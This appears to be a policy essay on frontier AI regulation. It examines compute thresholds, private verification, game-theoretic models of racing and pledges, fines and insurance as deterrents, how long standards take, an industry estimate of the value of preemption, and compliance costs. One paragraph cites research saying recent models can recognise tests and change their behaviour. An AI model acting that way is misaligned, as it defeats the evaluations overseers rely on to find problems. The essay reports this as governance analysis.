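Regulators usually know less about frontier models than the companies they would regulate. Anderljung and colleagues concede that a regulator without enough expertise may serve the industry, and recommend independent advice and a waiting period before officials can take jobs with the companies they oversaw. Winter and Bullock make a similar criticism of the precautionary principle, which says that governments should act against a possible catastrophe before the science is certain. They argue that the principle gives little guidance on what to regulate if nobody knows what the danger is.

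Early rules can also lock in a mistaken idea of which models are dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of SB 1047, a California bill aimed at the most capable models, which would have applied to those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, at about the time OpenAI released o1, a model whose answers improve when it has more computing time to work on them. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The bill would have missed a model that was better at some dangerous skills than models it covered.

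Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that letting an agency update the threshold would be enough, because training computation may become a worse guide to capability no matter how often officials revise the figure. Their example is a strong argument against writing a technical number into a statute, but a much weaker one against a general duty to test, which would have applied to o1-mini as easily as to the larger model.

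Rules meant to restrain the leading developers may also protect them from smaller competitors, because compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A $10 million safety assessment would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 10 per cent at one with $100 million. Exempting small companies would remove that burden, but the exemption might also cover a small company that can reproduce a dangerous capability cheaply.

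### Proposals in between

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to developers instead of to models or their uses. The rules would cover any company that spent more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They estimate that only five to ten American companies work at the frontier, so officials could identify them more easily than measure the training computation of each new model. The rules could then address risks that do not come from any single model, such as the theft of an algorithm, sabotage by an employee, or dozens of small models working together.

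They also warn against a law that applies only once a model shows a dangerous property. A developer could avoid such a law by not looking for the property. A spending threshold removes this incentive, and a high threshold addresses much of the concern about start-ups. However, it doesn't cover imitators that spend less than the threshold.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has since argued for private verification in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He wants a national transparency rule, government tests for national security risks, and a network of independent organisations that would inspect the largest developers and check their claims about safeguards. His examples include METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models. He rejects a licensing body like the US Food and Drug Administration, arguing that the risks of a general-purpose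 technology are too varied for one agency and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on that agency. He also rejects leaving the matter to the market, after Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities.

Inspection would help outsiders, who cannot judge test results themselves. But inspectors need access, and an inspector that a company chooses and pays may hesitate to publish bad news. Private verification also needs customers, insurers or the state to impose some consequence for failure.

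Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The main danger is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, the government would have to check results and withdraw licences from regulators that fall short, which is feasible for frequent harms such as fraud. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient regulator could have a perfect record for years.

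Another compromise is to put principles in the statute and technical detail in standards, as the EU has done for product safety since the 1980s. Experts can revise a standard without asking parliament to amend the law, but late standards can delay the law, as happened with Europe's rules on high-risk AI.

Winter and Bullock say governments should prepare before deciding how strictly to regulate. They recommend reporting duties, whistleblower protection, the capacity to test models, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They say the burden on companies would be negligible and taxpayers would bear most of the cost. A government that regards any reporting duty as red tape would still object. But their central point, that officials cannot build this capacity during a crisis, is persuasive even if no crisis comes. Preparation might also influence companies before any law exists,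 by making a future law more credible.

### How a threat of law can raise voluntary standards

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model how companies can prevent regulation by restraining themselves first. The public can campaign for regulation but must pay to organise. Voluntary restraint leaves less for a law to add, so if companies do enough, a campaign is no longer worth the cost. This resembles a standard account of business strategy, in which a company keeps a rival out of its market by making entry unprofitable. In the model, the public takes the place of the rival.

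In a simplified version with invented numbers, a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public, and a campaign for it would cost $20 million and certainly succeed. If companies did nothing, the public would campaign and come out $80 million ahead. But if companies adopted a voluntary standard worth $80 million to the public, the law would add only $20 million. That would just cover the cost of the campaign, so the public would gain nothing by starting one, and the companies would have no reason to offer more.

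| Cost of the campaign | Chance that the law passes | Value of the voluntary standard that prevents the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Certain | $80 million |
| $60 million | Certain | $40 million |
| $20 million | 1 in 2 | $60 million |
| $20 million | 1 in 5 | Nothing |

To get the figure in the last column, divide the cost of the campaign by its chance of success and subtract the result from the value of the law. When the law has only one chance in five, the expected gain from a $20 million campaign only equals its cost, even if companies do nothing, so companies need not offer anything. A weaker threat of law therefore leads to a weaker voluntary standard, or to none if the threat is weak enough.

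This does not necessarily hurt the public. In the first row, people receive $80 million in protection without paying for a campaign, so they are as well off as they would have been with the law. Companies avoid both the stricter rule and the expense of fighting it. In the last row, however, the public gets nothing, because a law that would have helped it is not politically feasible.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. As membership grew, companies reduced their releases. The result supports the theory, but a larger conservation movement could plausibly strengthen some other motives for voluntary restraint even if no new law were expected. The other motives listed by Innes and Sam (2008) include fear of lawsuits and boycotts, the hope of fewer inspections, and the hope of provoking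 strict rules that cost rivals more.

The theory fits frontier AI in one important respect, because a national campaign for AI legislation is expensive and may end in a veto. The theory also implies that a federal ban on state AI laws, with no federal standard in their place, would weaken voluntary standards too, since companies would have less reason to adopt them to prevent legislation. The Democratic victories of November 2026 should strengthen voluntary standards to the extent that they make a law more likely.

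Pollution was better suited to self-regulation than frontier AI is in two other ways. American factories have had to report many of their toxic releases by law since the late 1980s, so the public could check whether voluntary cuts were real. Companies also often cut pollution by installing equipment, which stays in place after the political threat has passed, whereas an AI developer can quickly rewrite its frontier safety framework.

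Governments sometimes join voluntary arrangements themselves, offering companies modest technical help and good publicity for meeting a goal. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, notes that earlier work treated such agreements as a cheap and superior alternative to regulation. In his more general model, they may instead be weak tools that a government uses because political opposition has blocked a stronger one. CAISI's testing agreements with developers could be of either kind, and would look much the same in both cases.

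### Races, pledges and punishment

Maxwell and colleagues' model is about companies and the public, while another group of models focuses on rivalry between companies. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams racing to build a dominant AI system. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which require money and time, or skips them and moves faster. The winner takes a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that skips precautions risks losing all its gains in a disaster. Over time, teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more.

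In the main example, an unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. The results below come from the formulas, assuming a 60 per cent chance of disaster for a team that always skips precautions. They set each team's expected payoff at 100 when both are safe, and leave out the small sums that teams earn or spend in each round.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team is safe** | 100 | 0 |
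| **Team is unsafe** | 120 | 60 |

If one team skips safety precautions and its rival takes them, the unsafe team wins the whole prize instead of half, gets it 1.5 times as fast, and keeps it 40 per cent of the time. Its expected payoff is 100 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 120, compared with 100 for each team if both take precautions. Skipping precautions leaves a team better off whatever its rival does, so both teams skip them and end up with 60 each.

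Han and colleagues call this range of risks the dilemma zone. It begins where the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of an unsafe team, because above that point two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones. It ends at 1 − 1/(3s), where the danger is high enough to make teams cautious without any rule. If s is 1.5, the zone covers chances of disaster between 33 and 78 per cent. Regulation helps inside the zone, is unnecessary above it, and reduces the teams' total gains below it, where the risk is worth taking. With more than two teams, the upper limit rises because it is more likely that at least one will cut corners and win.

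These results apply to a short race, in which the prize is worth far more than the income earned along the way. In a race of 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000, the prize is worth 100 a round, compared with 4 from selling intermediate products. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, and teams earn almost all their income from current sales. Safe teams then do well without help, and any remaining conflict arises because teams take too few risks. Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring in that case.

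It is hard to say which kind of race frontier developers are in, because they talk about a decisive lead but also have a fast-growing income from present models. The model's treatment of harm fits less well, because it measures welfare as the average payoff of the racers. Han and colleagues report that their conclusions for the short race survive when the racers share the losses, but this still leaves out harm to others, such as hospitals and their patients. Suppose each disaster harmed outsiders nine times as much as it harmed the team responsible. Adding that loss to the formula lowers the point at which safety becomes better for everyone from 33 per cent to about 3 per cent. The teams' own incentives would not change, so the dilemma would stretch from about 3 to 78 per cent. For catastrophic risks, the published version probably understates the need for rules.

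Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added ways for a safe team to influence its rival. A safe team could punish an unsafe rival, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to collaborate, which slows both teams. If the punishment slows both teams equally and is severe enough to stop progress, safety prevails throughout the dilemma zone. Merely copying the rival's last move does not help in a short race. However, punishment also discourages risks that are worth taking. Rewards, such as sharing staff or knowledge with a safe team, avoid this problem in several of the cases they studied.

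A regulator could limit punishment to the dilemma zone only if it knew the risk in advance, and with a new technology it rarely does. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore models teams that choose whether to make a safety pledge. The pledge takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team pledges and then cheats, its rival or an outside institution can punish it. A team that refuses to pledge can take risks without being punished.

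The table shows why this can work. If either team refuses the pledge, both race and each expects a payoff of 60. If both pledge and keep their word, each expects 100, minus the cost of the agreement. A team that pledged and then cheated would expect 120, so a penalty of slightly more than 20 is enough to make keeping the pledge the better choice. If the risk were only 20 per cent, two unsafe teams would expect 120 each, so both would decline the pledge, which is the better outcome in the model. The regulator doesn't need to know the risk, because the teams choose the better option themselves.

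In Han and colleagues' model, voluntary pledges succeed only because someone punishes the teams that break them. Without punishment, a dishonest team could make the pledge, break it and collect its payoff of 120, which would make the agreement worthless. Han and colleagues call the pledge a binding agreement, so it is closer to a contract than to a typical frontier safety framework. Frontier developers can punish each other, but they may not, because a joint refusal to deal with a rival might break competition law, and accusing another developer of cutting corners invites scrutiny of the accuser's own tests.

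The need for regulation also depends on how influence is spread among companies. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes simulations in which some teams have far more connections and influence than others. Private and common interests conflicted much less there than among teams with similar connections, and regulation was much less necessary. A respected leader might therefore set an example that others follow. But the leading frontier developers are few and watch one another closely, which looks more like the case of similar connections.

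These models are better at identifying which factors matter than at estimating how much they matter. Nobody has measured the "speed" gained by skipping safety work, and some of that work, such as making an AI system follow instructions reliably, also improves the product. But the result about punishment depends little on the exact figures.

### What a breach has to cost

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of punishment exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose, in an invented example, that a developer could gain $100 million by releasing a model before finishing the required tests, and that one in five such breaches is punished. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to deter the developer. A $1 million fine would be too small because its expected cost is $0.2 million, whereas a $1 billion fine would be enough because its expected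 cost is $200 million.

The chance of punishment matters as much as the size of the fine. If that chance fell to one in twenty, the billion-dollar fine would have an expected cost of only $50 million and would no longer deter. There are reasons to think detection will get harder. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model's parameters and training records might not reveal a problem. He compared six systems of AI oversight and suggests that disclosure helps less as models become more capable than their overseers. He made all the ratings himself and offers the pattern as a hypothesis, so it is more a reason for concern than a finding. Whistleblowers and inspectors would make detection more likely.

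Customers could punish the developer even if a government did not. If news of the breach would lead them to cancel contracts worth $600 million in profit, a one-in-five chance of that loss would have an expected cost of $120 million, more than the developer gained. But customers leave a supplier mainly when it lets them down. A bank whose AI system works perfectly may stay with its developer even after someone uses the same model to attack a stranger.

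An insurer has a more direct interest, since it may have to pay for the damage, and it can inspect the developer before offering cover. Suppose the insurer discovers the missing tests in four cases out of five and refuses cover, and the developer then loses $150 million in business from customers who insist on insurance. The expected cost is again $120 million. A much smaller penalty is enough because the developer is more likely to face it.

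In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think insurers could perform this role, as they did when they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the hazards of electricity. An insurer could require an audit against a safety standard and use test results to set the price. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but he and his colleagues acknowledge that it is still far off. Policies written for other purposes now cover most AI risk without pricing it, and some insurers have begun to exclude it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed that their clients managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

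Insurance is least effective against the risks for which frontier safety standards matter most. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a single defect could produce claims from thousands of clients at once. Trout and colleagues conclude that ordinary policies can't cover the worst risks, including biological weapons and loss of control, and suggest other arrangements, such as a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers it covers, special liability rules and government guarantees. Much of the cover for more ordinary harm also depends on law, because an insurer has reason to care about injured third parties only if they can sue its client and win.

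### What the evidence should show

If voluntary standards are sufficient, we would expect developers to keep their promises even when this means losing sales to a rival, and someone to penalize those that don't. If the standards depend on the threat of law, we would expect them to get stronger when legislation looks more likely and weaker when it looks less likely. The two accounts lead to different expectations about company conduct, insurance and the effect of new laws.

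| What to look at | If voluntary standards suffice | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Promises that become expensive | Developers keep them even when rivals move ahead | Developers weaken, reinterpret or drop them |
| Changes in the political threat | Standards hold when a law becomes less likely | Standards loosen when the threat fades and tighten when it returns |
| Known breaches | Customers, insurers or other developers impose costs as large as the gain | The company suffers brief criticism and keeps the gain |
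| Developers that refuse to take part | They lose business or eventually join | They gain ground on the companies that did |
| New binding laws | They mostly write down what companies already do | Companies start doing things they had left undone |

A company's good conduct while legislators are debating a bill fits both accounts, because the company may be acting out of conviction or trying to stop the bill. Its conduct after the bill has failed is a better test. Similarly, if a new law changes nothing, companies may already have been careful, or the law may require too little. A few years without a catastrophe would prove almost nothing, because even if careless development caused one disaster every twenty years on average, there would be about a 78 per cent chance of getting through any five years without one.

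## How long standards take and what compliance costs

California's law on the most capable AI models took about a third of the time that the international standards system allows for an ordinary standard. This suggests a flaw in the argument, often made by people who prefer voluntary or technical standards, that legislation takes too long for a field that changes every few months. Speed matters because companies have little reason to fear a law that would arrive after the models it covers have gone out of use.

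### From first step to finished rule

ISO measures development time from the date members approve a proposal for a new standard. According to course slides from Standards Norway, publication may then take up to 36 months, or as few as nine by the shortest route. An older ISO planner gave committees a choice of two, three or four years, with three as the default.

Voting takes up much of this time. A committee draft goes to an eight-week ballot, which the committee may skip. The next draft needs eight weeks for translation and twelve for a vote by national bodies. Another ISO planner allows about 20 weeks more for a final ballot and publication. Together these steps, including the optional ballot, take about 48 weeks even if nobody objects.

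The official timeline also excludes preliminary work. ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a blog post by a long-standing member of an ISO committee, reports that under revised rules a committee must finish this work within 24 months or it is cancelled. A standard could therefore take five years from the start of preliminary work to publication without the committee missing a deadline.

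| Document | Start | Finish | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ISO standard | Approval of the proposal | Publication | Up to 36 |
| European harmonised standards for high-risk AI | Commission's request, May 2023 | Due April 2025, still incomplete in November 2025 | 23 planned, more than 30 in fact |
| NIST zero draft on AI testing | Pilot project announced, March 2025 | Outline published, July 2025 | 4, for the outline alone |
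| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | First plenary, September 2024 | Publication, July 2025 | 9 |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduction, March 2025 | In force, January 2027 | 22 |
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 39 |
| Anthropic's frontier safety framework | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | 9 |

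Companies can revise their own documents fastest. Drafting may have taken less than the nine months between Anthropic's versions, and the company had issued version 2.2 about six weeks after version 2.1. It needed no other organisation's consent for either change.

Europe's formal standards process has fallen behind schedule. The Commission gave the committees 23 months to write the standards, but after 30 months the set was still so incomplete that the Commission proposed postponing the duties that depended on it. In October 2025 the committees adopted emergency measures and hoped to finish by late 2026. The measures let a draft that passes the main vote go straight to publication without a second formal vote. This saves months, but national bodies lose their last chance to reject a text. After publication, the Commission must still assess each standard before citing it in the Official Journal.

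NIST's zero drafts give a private standards body an early text to work from. A good draft might let that body use a process closer to ISO's nine-month route. The draft would still have to go through ballots, and an outline that took four months is still far from a standard that a laboratory could follow.

SB 53 moved faster than its twelve months suggest, because its main duties on frontier developers were added only in July 2025 and the governor signed it that September. The count could fairly start earlier, with SB 1047, which he had vetoed the year before. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 1047 was the first state or national bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. It was introduced in February 2024, and counting from then gives a total of 23 months, still well short of 36.

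The table doesn't show that legislatures are simply quicker, for two reasons. First, only laws that passed have a finishing date. Statutes would look much slower if the table could include Britain's promised bill or the frontier bills that have failed in Congress. Second, legislators had an easier job than a standards committee would have had. They could move quickly partly because they required developers to publish a safety framework and left the tests to the developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, found that the modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed. California's legislators added a requirement to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

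Writing a checkable test method takes longer than requiring one, whoever writes it. Legislators can therefore pass a statute before standards exist, but the companies it regulates will then decide much of what it requires in practice.

### What the models do in the meantime

Trout and colleagues write that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. METR, which developed the best-known version of this measure, records how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. It originally estimated, from data for 2019 to 2025, that this length doubled about every seven months.

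If task length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T months. During a 36-month standards process, it would grow by a factor of 512 at the faster rate (nine doublings) and about 35 at the slower rate (just over five doublings).

| Time taken | Example | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | EU Code of Practice | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
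| 12 months | SB 53 | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 23 months | SB 1047's introduction to SB 53 in force | 54 times | 10 times |
| 36 months | Typical ISO standard | 512 times | 35 times |

If a committee began work when the best models could handle a one-hour task, at the faster rate they could handle a 512-hour task, or about three months of full-time work, by the time the committee published its standard. A cyber test designed for the first models might involve exploiting a single known flaw. The later models could perhaps plan and carry out a whole intrusion, but a high score on the old test would be almost no evidence of whether they could.

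The calculation is rough, and shortening the doubling time from seven months to four multiplies the 36-month result by nearly fifteen. METR has also warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which the strongest models had reached by spring 2026. Nine more doublings would bring models to tasks that take a person about four years. Nobody has a set of such tasks, so nobody could confirm that the trend had continued that far.

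Task length is also a poor measure of danger. Most of the tasks come from software work, so a model that can work 512 times as long is not 512 times as likely to help someone make a biological weapon. A model that completes a task half the time may be useless to an attacker who has only one chance, but good enough for one who has thousands. Some parts of a standard also hardly depend on capability. For example, a rule that developers must record who can copy a model's parameters makes as much sense for next year's model as for this year's. The figures are mainly a reason to worry about tests and numerical thresholds, which go out of date soonest.

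### Keeping a standard current

One remedy is to write requirements about process. A law can require developers to assess risks, publish their methods and report serious incidents within 15 days, and these duties still apply when models improve. The EU took this approach for the most capable models. CSIS describes the AI Act's four additional duties for them as broadly worded, with the detail left to the code of practice. But such rules give little guidance. A developer that runs a weak assessment may comply as fully as one that runs a thorough one, and a regulator who thinks the assessment was weak has no specific requirement to cite.

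Numerical thresholds give developers much more guidance, but only for a while. CSIS cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models. In May 2026, Epoch listed three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and around fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. An American-style threshold of 10^26 would therefore cover three models, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cover about eighteen. Developers often keep their training figures private, so the real numbers may well be higher. This secrecy also weakens the thresholds, because outsiders can't easily check whether a model exceeds them.

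Legislators can also base a threshold too closely on the most recent surprise. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and drafters of New York's RAISE Act appear to have responded with a special category for "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of a larger one. The category would have applied from $5 million in computing costs. CSIS points out that it would have missed a small, dangerous model made by another technique. The final law did not include the category.

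Scheduled revision deals with the problem directly. Most of the frameworks that CSIS compared require developers to review their safety policies, generally at least once a year. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold between annual reviews. Reviewing every four months would limit that growth to a doubling, but developers might then spend much of their time preparing for rules that were about to change, and evaluators might not finish a new test before the next review began. Every revision also gives opponents of a rule another chance to weaken it.

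The remaining option is to let a technical body make the changes. The EU's AI Office can apply the strictest duties to a model below 10^25 operations if it judges the risk to be systemic. Under an early version of SB 53, California's attorney general could only have reported that smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, and the legislature would have had to pass another law to cover them. CSIS calls this procedure potentially much longer, "albeit more democratic". The choice between the two approaches depends partly on who should be able to impose a costly duty on a company that legislators never mentioned.

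Delegation also needs a body that can do the work. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most did fairly well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. The assessment uses public documents, so it may miss skills that governments have not disclosed. But its findings are consistent with the United States, where a centre with seventeen assigned tasks had no permanent head.

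A workable arrangement probably combines these remedies, with the statute setting duties that will stay relevant for years and a technical body revising the tests at least yearly. The statute should also state what developers must do if the technical detail is late, because otherwise the law can't take effect until the slowest committee finishes.

### The $600 billion estimate

The red-tape objection is about cost as well as speed. Its best-known figure comes from CCIA, a technology trade association that wants a single national rulebook. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. S&P Global (2025) reported the figure that December, when supporters of a moratorium hoped to attach one to the annual defence bill.

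| Part of the estimate | How Wagener calculated it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| $39 billion from cheaper federal contracts | $1.3 trillion of professional services × 20% more AI adoption × a 15% gain in productivity | Preemption causes the extra adoption, and contractors pass on all the savings |
| $561 billion in extra tax revenue | 17.3% of the additional GDP from AI, which reaches 1.5% of GDP by 2035 | Without preemption, the economy gains nothing from AI by 2035 |

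Tax revenue makes up nearly 94 per cent of the total, so the estimate depends mostly on the second row. Wagener took the 1.5 per cent from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, which had estimated what AI would add to the American economy. He then used the official forecast of GDP as the outcome under state regulation and added the gain to get the outcome under preemption, which credits preemption with everything AI is expected to contribute.

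Wagener's reason is that conflicting state laws would slow adoption so much that most of the domestic benefit would arrive after the ten-year period. But he gives no evidence that most of the benefit would be delayed that long, let alone all of it. If preemption preserved half of the gain, the extra revenue would be about $280 billion, and if it preserved a tenth, about $56 billion. An estimate of the cost of state regulation should include evidence for the size of that fraction.

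The estimate of contract savings has a similar but smaller problem. Multiplying 20 per cent by 15 per cent gives the correct gain, 3 per cent, only if another 20 in every 100 workers start using AI. If 40 in 100 already use it and adoption grows by 20 per cent, to 48, the gain would be 1.2 per cent and the saving about $16 billion. Wagener took the 15 per cent from CCIA's own research and chose the 20 per cent as an illustration.

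An earlier version shows how much the result depends on such choices. Six months before, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener put the saving at up to $269 billion. He assumed that AI made workers 25 per cent more productive, so the contract savings were higher than in the later version, at $65 billion, but the tax revenue was lower, at $204 billion. He based the revenue on a forecast that AI would add 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, worth $120 billion, and multiplied that amount by ten. But growth accumulates, so output in the tenth year alone would be about $1.2 trillion higher. Over all ten years, his inputs give $6.6 trillion of extra output and about $1.1 trillion in revenue. The earlier figure was therefore too low on his own assumptions, and the same method can produce $269 billion, $600 billion or more than $1 trillion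 without any new information about state laws.

CFO Dive notes that CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. These companies' interest in preemption is a reason to check Wagener's analysis, which fails for reasons unrelated to its funding. Wagener also does not subtract the cost of complying with a federal standard or of any harm that the displaced state laws would have prevented. A year after the figure appeared, Broadband Breakfast still described it as dependent on CCIA's own assumptions, with no independent estimate to support it.

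### How many state bills concern frontier safety

Wagener's other widely quoted number, the 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures. It is a fair count of bills that mention AI, but very few of them concern frontier models.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, found 210 bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI, leaving out those that mention AI in passing, amend criminal law or deal with subjects such as elections. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) classed 2.9 per cent of these, six or seven bills, as concerning frontier or foundation models. Another 5.4 per cent, about a dozen, were "AI safety" bills on matters such as testing and whistleblowers. Even if all of these concerned frontier developers, they would make up less than 2 per cent of the 1,134 bills. That percentage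 is approximate because the two organisations collected their bills separately.

Other counts are of the same order of magnitude. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reviewed the bills in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* (2025). He judged that about 40 per cent were not really about AI and that about 90 per cent of the rest placed no specific requirements on developers, which leaves around 60 out of 1,000. He would be surprised if more than 40 or so mattered for frontier development in a given year, and expected most of those to fail. Adler favours regulation. Dean Ball is much more wary of it, but he also wrote, in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, that the vast majority of the bills were "not worthy of concern".

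Most of the remaining bills deal with government's own use of AI and with familiar consumer problems. *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (Public Utility Center, University of Florida, 2026) found 223 bills on the public sector, 113 on consumer protection, 91 on labelling and transparency, 72 on child safety, and 64 on biometrics and deepfakes. Some of these may impose real costs on a company that sells hiring software or a chatbot for teenagers, but they don't show how much it costs to test a frontier model for cyber capability.

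The figure of 131 enacted laws is even weaker as an argument about frontier rules. Wagener's data end on 10 July 2025, before states enacted that year's two frontier safety laws, California's SB 53 (signed in September) and New York's RAISE Act (signed in December). The total also depends on which laws are counted. It is 276 in the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?*, which includes state budgets that fund AI research.

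The patchwork has grown since then. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counted more than 1,500 AI bills under consideration by June 2026. According to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, legislators in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah had introduced bills on catastrophic risks from foundation models. The Massachusetts bill copies California's text, but most of the others add provisions of their own.

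For a frontier developer, the cost of this variety depends on whether the laws conflict or merely differ. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce argues that national companies are effectively bound by the strictest state law. If so, a developer can often comply once for the whole country. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, so a developer that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. It still has to follow two sets of definitions and perhaps fill in two forms. The case for preemption would be much stronger if obeying one state's frontier law meant breaking another's. Adler asked critics to name such contradictions, and a long list would be more persuasive than the number of bills.

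### What compliance costs a developer

The official European estimates are modest. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost a further €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these add 5 to 9 per cent to the cost of the system. A company without a quality management system would also have to set one up. The study behind the assessment estimated that this would cost €193,000 to €330,000, which could be a serious expense for a small supplier.

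The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that receives technology industry funding, used figures from the same study to forecast a cost of €31 billion over five years and a fall of almost 20 per cent in European AI investment. Three researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, including one who led the original study, objected that this treated the worst case as typical. The cost share in the forecast applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. These were all predictions made before the law was finalised. The 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models, so none of the figures can be applied to frontier developers.

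There appears to be no comparably detailed independent estimate for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The laws limit who has to pay. As CSIS explains, both use a revenue threshold of $500 million in the preceding year alongside the threshold of 10^26 operations. If a developer just above both thresholds hired 20 specialists at $500,000 each to write its framework, run its assessments and report incidents, it would spend $10 million, or 2 per cent of its revenue. These salaries are an assumption, but the real cost would have to be several times higher to threaten even a company of that size.

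The European threshold, by contrast, has no revenue test, so a young company with little income could owe the full set of duties if it trained a model above 10^25 operations. Such a company would already have raised a lot of money for computing, so the cost of compliance would probably not stop it, though it might matter to a university or a non-profit laboratory.

Delay could cost a developer much more than staff. If a new model were to bring in 30 per cent of a company's $10 billion annual revenue, each month's delay would cost the company $250 million in sales, 25 times as much as the team of specialists. The objection to red tape is therefore strongest against a licence, which makes a developer wait for official permission. It is much weaker against a duty to publish and follow a framework, because a developer can do most of that work while the model is still in training.

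There is little evidence that rules have delayed models. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's figures, the rate of delayed or withheld releases is only four percentage points higher in the EU than in Britain, and that gap includes the effects of everything that distinguishes the EU, such as its privacy and competition rules, as well as the AI Act. The figures also count all releases equally, so a week's delay to a minor product matters as much as the absence of a leading model. A modest deterrent effect on investment would be hard to detect by comparing spending before and after a law, because spending on AI has been rising so quickly for other reasons.

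A lack of assurance can also delay adoption. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which some 60 per cent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. In another survey, more than 90 per cent wanted insurance tailored to frontier AI. These answers lend some support to the claim that people adopt technology faster when they trust it, an effect that Wagener's calculation leaves out. But the business leaders were worried about mistakes in their own companies, and a standard against biological weapons would do little to reassure them. The reasons people give in surveys may also differ from what held them back.

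The largest gap in the evidence concerns benefits. No study has measured how much harm a frontier safety standard prevents, and it is hard to see how one could, since the catastrophes are rare and some have never happened. It is still possible to calculate how much a standard would have to reduce the risk to pay for itself. Suppose ten developers each spent $10 million a year, or $100 million in total. Trout and colleagues describe a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage that could set off a wider slowdown and erase several trillion dollars of GDP. Counting only the direct damage, the standard would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of such an event by one in 1,000. If the total loss were $3 trillion, a reduction of one in 30,000 would be enough. For a disaster that caused $1 billion in damage, the level at which several state laws begin to call a risk catastrophic,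 the reduction would have to be one in ten.

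## Whether companies have kept their voluntary safety commitments

Until the EU's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, the standards for frontier models were mostly developers' own promises. The leading companies did much of what they promised in 2023. By the summer of 2026, however, four of them had weakened probably the most important promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous. Two of those four then stopped some of their work anyway.

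### What the scores measure

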